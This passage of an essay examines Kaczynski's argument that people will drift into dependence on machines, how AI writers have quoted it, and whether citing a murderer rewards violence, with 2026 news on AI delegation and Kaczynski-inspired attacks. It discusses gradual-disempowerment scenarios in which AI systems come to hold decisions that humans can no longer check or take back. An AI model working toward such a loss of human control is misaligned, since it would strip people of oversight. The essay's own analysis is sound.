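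Davidson argues for waiting because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and to use AI against it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose the ability to correct the problem as it develops. In Kaczynski's passage, people might never get a warning, since results improve each time they hand a decision to machines. Davidson's advice is sound only if people notice the loss while they can still reverse it.

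### Evidence from 2026

People are delegating more work to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statements that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up the development of its next model. An AI developer is likely to delegate sooner than most organisations, so the figure is weak evidence about the wider economy. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's staff could no longer judge the work or take it back.

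Kaczynski thought his scenario didn't require a deliberate handover of control to machines, but some people may want one. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, describes a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. Some people inside Anthropic reportedly thought that sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decisions. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

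The dispute doesn't show how common the wish for a handover is, or that anyone is acting on it. Amodei's position is more relevant to gradual drift. He opposes giving AI the power to govern but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs and writing software, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Kaczynski's scenario consists of such sensible decisions about particular tasks, so a firm rule against AI government would not prevent it, though Amodei also said it may make sense to slow or stop some deployments.

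Labour's share of income is worth watching because Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall towards zero as AI replaces human work. A modest fall would be weak evidence for their argument, since profits can grow faster than wages for many reasons besides AI. Even a much larger fall wouldn't settle whether people can keep power through property and votes after their work has lost its value, which is what Davidson and Kulveit disagree about.

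## How have writers on AI used the passage, and should they cite it?

Neither Christiano nor Kulveit and colleagues mention Kaczynski, but other writers on AI have quoted the dependence passage since 1999. Very few of them discuss whether it is right to quote a murderer. The computer scientist Bill Joy does so in a few sentences, the blogger Jason Crawford in a forum comment and part of a short post, and Moen in the opening and closing pages of a journal article. Readers have to infer much of the debate from how writers have used the passage.

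### Kurzweil and Joy

Ray Kurzweil printed the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which he looks forward to people gaining near immortality by merging with machines. He put it under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and didn't name Kaczynski until the next page.

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in autumn 1998 and left with part of the unpublished book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that this passage troubled him most. He had strong personal reasons to reject anything by Kaczynski, because one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, also a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily be the next target. He called the attacks murderous and "criminally insane". But he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite didn't answer the argument, and he admitted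 to seeing some merit in the reasoning of "this single passage".

Joy began showing friends the passage in Kurzweil's book and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. He also showed them a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that competing robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. Danny Hillis, a computer designer Joy greatly respected, was calmer about the future Kurzweil described. He said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured, and Kaczynski's argument gives a reason not to be, because it holds that people drift into dependence by getting used to each change.

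Joy did little with that argument. He treated it as a case of unintended consequences, like antibiotic resistance caused by overuse, and moved on to his main fear, that small groups might misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots that can copy themselves. He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous of these technologies.

Within weeks, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) replied that Joy's proposal was unworkable and unethical, and criticized him for ignoring people who had studied these dangers for years. It never mentioned Kaczynski, although an opponent could have used the Unabomber to discredit Joy.

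Researchers later cited Kaczynski too. *Man and Machine* (2013), an essay on trust and accountability in AI, quotes the passage in a footnote and cites Joy as the intermediate source. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) includes the manifesto in its reference list.

### Kelly and Moen

In the 2009 essay that The Roots of Progress quotes, Kevin Kelly uses Kaczynski's life as evidence against him. Kaczynski's Montana cabin was crammed with things he had bought, including boots, snowshoes, food and explosives, and after 25 years he still wasn't making his own. Kelly adds that other opponents of civilisation write their attacks on fast computers while drinking coffee. He concludes that "absolutely nobody else wants" the life Kaczynski recommended.

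Kaczynski went on buying manufactured boots, which is a fair argument against his remedy, because he claimed that people would be better off without industrial society. It weakens the dependence passage much less, because it suggests how hard it is to stop depending on that society, even for a man who hated it enough to kill for its destruction.

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen criticises the value judgement behind the manifesto. He notes that Kaczynski worries about power plants failing but not about rain failing to come, and about oppressive bureaucracies but not oppressive tribes. Moen also finds some of Kaczynski's worries in writers who want to use technology to improve human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom fears an AI arms race, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that technology is giving people powers that their evolved moral instincts can't handle. Both recommend research,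 stronger institutions and international cooperation, which shows that a person can share these worries without wanting to destroy modern technology.

### A quiz on LessWrong

In April 2023 Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history and value of technological progress, posted *Quote quiz* on LessWrong. He gave readers a paragraph about humanity drifting into dependence on AI and asked them to say who wrote it without looking it up. He told them he had replaced a few words to bring it up to date.

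One reader wrote down probabilities for who wrote the passage before checking. They gave 20% to Marvin Minsky or another AI researcher of his generation, 18% to whoever first wrote about superintelligence, 15% to Alan Turing and 8% to Eliezer Yudkowsky early in his career. They gave the remaining 39% to "all my guesses were wrong", which was correct. Another reader was startled to learn that Kaczynski wrote it, because they had thought he opposed technology in general.

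We can't tell from these few forum comments how most people would respond, but at least one reader familiar with the field found the paragraph plausible as the work of a respected AI researcher. Crawford had helped make it plausible by changing "machines" to "AI" throughout and starting the excerpt after the sentence in which Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. Without that assumption, the paragraph reads more like a comment on the AI of 2023.

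Before Crawford revealed the author, a reader asked him whether he meant to cast doubt on the view by associating it with its source, or to boost the source by showing that part of it was sensible. Crawford said he meant neither, and was interested in the history of the idea and in what evidence its author could and couldn't have had. He added that the idea was older than computers and modern neural networks, so it can't have depended on evidence about either.

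Crawford didn't say whether this should make people more or less confident in the idea, and it can do either. An argument that doesn't rely on facts about a particular kind of machine doesn't become obsolete when engineers build a different kind. If people in different centuries reach it independently, it may follow from simple facts about delegation that anyone can observe. But Kaczynski may not have reached it independently, since he later named Ellul as the main proponent of the view that people can't control technology's overall development.

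The idea's age is also a reason to be suspicious of it. Someone who was convinced in 1863 or 1995, without having seen an intelligent machine, might have stayed convinced however such machines turned out. The belief could then come more from a recurring fear of new machinery than from anything the machines do. We can't tell from the idea's age which explanation is right. We would learn more by finding out whether people who have delegated decisions to AI can still check those decisions and take them back.

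### After Kaczynski's death

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the creation of powerful AI. On 10 June, the day Kaczynski died by suicide in prison, Musk replied "He might not be wrong" to a tweet about him. Taylor (2023), in *He might not be wrong*, reports that the tweet quoted the manifesto's opening line, which calls the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster for the human race. Musk was therefore not endorsing the dependence passage, though his other remarks about AI make that easy to assume. A reader could accept everything in that passage and still think the Industrial Revolution was good for humanity.

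Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, said Kaczynski's machine scenarios would sound very familiar to anyone following current concerns about AI, and that he amplified "AI doomerism". It also predicted that debate about the manifesto's merits would move from the ideological fringes into the mainstream.

The newsletter noted that Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work*, published in 1995, the same year as the manifesto, also predicted that automation would take people's jobs, yet more people had jobs in 2023 than ever before. That counts against predictions of mass unemployment by 2023. It has little bearing on the dependence passage, which describes what would happen if machines could do everything better than people, something they couldn't do in 2023.

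### Does it matter who made the argument?

Crawford holds that people should evaluate ideas "on their merits", whoever held them. The dependence passage suits this rule well because Kaczynski reports no experiment and asks nobody to trust him. Readers can decide for themselves whether people delegate for the reasons he gives and whether they could stop. A commenter at Pessimists Archive objected that the ravings of the deranged are negligible evidence about the dangers of AI, since even a stopped clock is right twice a day. The commenter is right that Kaczynski's belief in the danger is no reason to believe in it, but readers can assess his argument without relying on his authority.

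Kaczynski's identity matters more to someone reading the rest of the manifesto. He chooses which facts to mention there, and readers who know what he wanted to justify have good reason to look for what he left out.

Pessimists Archive argued that taking Kaczynski's views on AI seriously is dangerous because, although he may have identified real problems, stopping technology is almost never the solution. It compared AI with pollution, saying he was right about the problem but wrong to oppose technologies that could help, such as nuclear power. This objection applies to today's critics of AI only if they also want to stop technology, and most of them don't. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, want research, regulation and better institutions. Another commenter similarly argued that the world could do without progress in a few exceptionally dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and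 continue with the rest.

When a writer presents Kaczynski as the genius who saw it all coming, the drama of his life can also make the argument seem more important than its merits justify.

### Credit

Writers should credit the people whose work they use. Joy took the passage from Kurzweil's book and built the opening of his essay on it, so he had to credit Kaczynski. A writer who reached a similar conclusion independently doesn't need to cite him, and similar wording or reasoning doesn't prove that the writer used his work.

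*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people will outsource more and more decisions to AI, until deciding for themselves only brings worse results, and that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. This is closer to Kaczynski than "Gradual Disempowerment" is, because it combines his account of delegation with something like his view of what people lose. But the paper cites "Gradual Disempowerment", and anyone who thinks that AI will decide better and that autonomy is precious could reach the same argument without reading Kaczynski. The likeness alone doesn't mean that the paper should cite him.

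Scholars also cite earlier work to show where an idea has appeared before, but Kaczynski has a weak claim to priority. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, in *One Lesson To Learn From Ted Kaczynski*, says Kaczynski drew heavily on a few thinkers without crediting them. He quotes the biographer Alston Chase, who called the manifesto an academic and popular cliché. The machine scenarios also have precursors. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces worries about self-reproducing and evolving machines back to the Industrial Revolution in Britain, and describes several stories in which machines meet everyone's basic needs. In John W. Campbell's *The Machine*, people spend most of their time on games and love affairs.

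A writer who only wants to show that the worry is old can cite Butler, or Ellul for the wider claim about technology, and leave Kaczynski out. But they are not perfect substitutes. In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, people might still choose to give up their machines, while the people in Kaczynski's passage have lost that choice. A writer who has taken the argument or its wording from Kaczynski also can't honestly credit Butler for it.

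### Rewarding violence

The strongest reason for leaving Kaczynski out is that every writer who quotes him helps to prove his claim that killing people would make his ideas last. He makes this claim in the manifesto's paragraph 96, which Agenda Publications' *Unabomber Condensed* reprinted a month after the Post's edition. He writes that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression, because a publisher would probably have rejected his essay if he had never done anything violent. Even if it had been published, he argues, few people would have read it and most would soon have forgotten it.

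Moen says that nobody should want violence to be an effective way to spread ideas, but he gives two reasons for discussing Kaczynski anyway. First, the ideas already have a large audience, partly through a television series, and he thinks it would be worst if they were widely known but never carefully criticised. When Moen wrote, the only other academic philosopher to have discussed them in detail was David Skrbina, who was very sympathetic to Kaczynski, though not to his calls for violence. Second, Moen thinks that explaining exactly where a violent ideologue goes wrong may deter potential followers, often more effectively than condemnation or threats of retaliation.

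Moen offers no evidence for that last claim, and he calls the role that philosophers can play modest. The claim depends on the criticism reaching readers whom an argument can persuade, and those readers probably don't subscribe to *Bioethics*. His first reason is better, but it applies only to criticism. A writer who quotes the passage to make a talk about AI more menacing gives Kaczynski more attention without offering the criticism that Moen thinks would justify it.

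How much a citation rewards Kaczynski also depends on how writers use the passage. A single footnote adds almost nothing to his fame, since he has already been the subject of television series. But if enough writers cited him respectfully, he would become a standard author, and a future attacker might notice that a bomber had gained that standing.

Some people still treat Kaczynski as a model. Kiernan Christ writes in Lawfare that the far right has claimed him as one of its own. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research institute in The Hague, reports that on 3 April 2026 police arrested a 26-year-old resident of Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski.

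Later that month prosecutors in San Francisco described an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *If I am going to advocate for others to kill* that, according to the authorities, the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail had written about AI's purported risk to humanity and had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, places the attack in a pattern of violence against executives and researchers going back at least to the Unabomber. That pattern is about who gets attacked, so it doesn't show that this suspect had read the manifesto. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, also points to Kaczynski in The National (2026) to show that such violence isn't new.

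These writers discuss Kaczynski as a forerunner of today's attackers, whereas Joy and Crawford were interested in his argument. There is little sign that the attacks have changed how people handle the dependence passage. The closest is a Tech Policy Press article arguing that apocalyptic talk about AI can drive frightened people to act, as Kaczynski's belief in a coming disaster drove him. If that is right, any warning about AI calls for care, even one that never mentions him, because leaving out his name doesn't make a prediction of catastrophe less frightening.

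### How to name him

Crawford withheld Kaczynski's name for days, and Kurzweil withheld it for one page. This lets readers judge the argument before they can react to the man. Joy's friends, and the LessWrong reader who was thinking of Turing, had to take the argument seriously.

Hiding the author's name has drawbacks, though. A reader who publicly agrees with the passage and then discovers that a terrorist wrote it may feel tricked, and the question about Crawford's purpose shows how quickly people suspect a trick. Someone who sees only the paragraph also can't know that its author went on to recommend destroying industrial society, or that he killed people to get it read. Kurzweil's delay in naming Kaczynski is easier to defend, because everyone who kept reading found out at once. But if a forum thread or a screenshot separates the quotation from the name, some readers will never learn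 who wrote it.

For most purposes, it is better to state Kaczynski's name and crimes at the start. Crawford (2024) did this when he returned to the manifesto in *Two mini-reviews*, and he still treated the argument fairly. He opened with the murders, then said he had expected the ravings of a lunatic but found readable prose with a clear inner logic, which made it easy to see where Kaczynski was right and where he went "disastrously wrong".

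Condemning Kaczynski doesn't guarantee good judgement about his ideas. In *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?*, Danaylov (2025) identifies him as a terrorist in the first paragraph and calls his actions monstrous. He then asks whether Kaczynski was one of the first thinkers to seriously predict the risks of AI, even though the same essay mentions Samuel Butler, who had warned about machines more than 130 years earlier.
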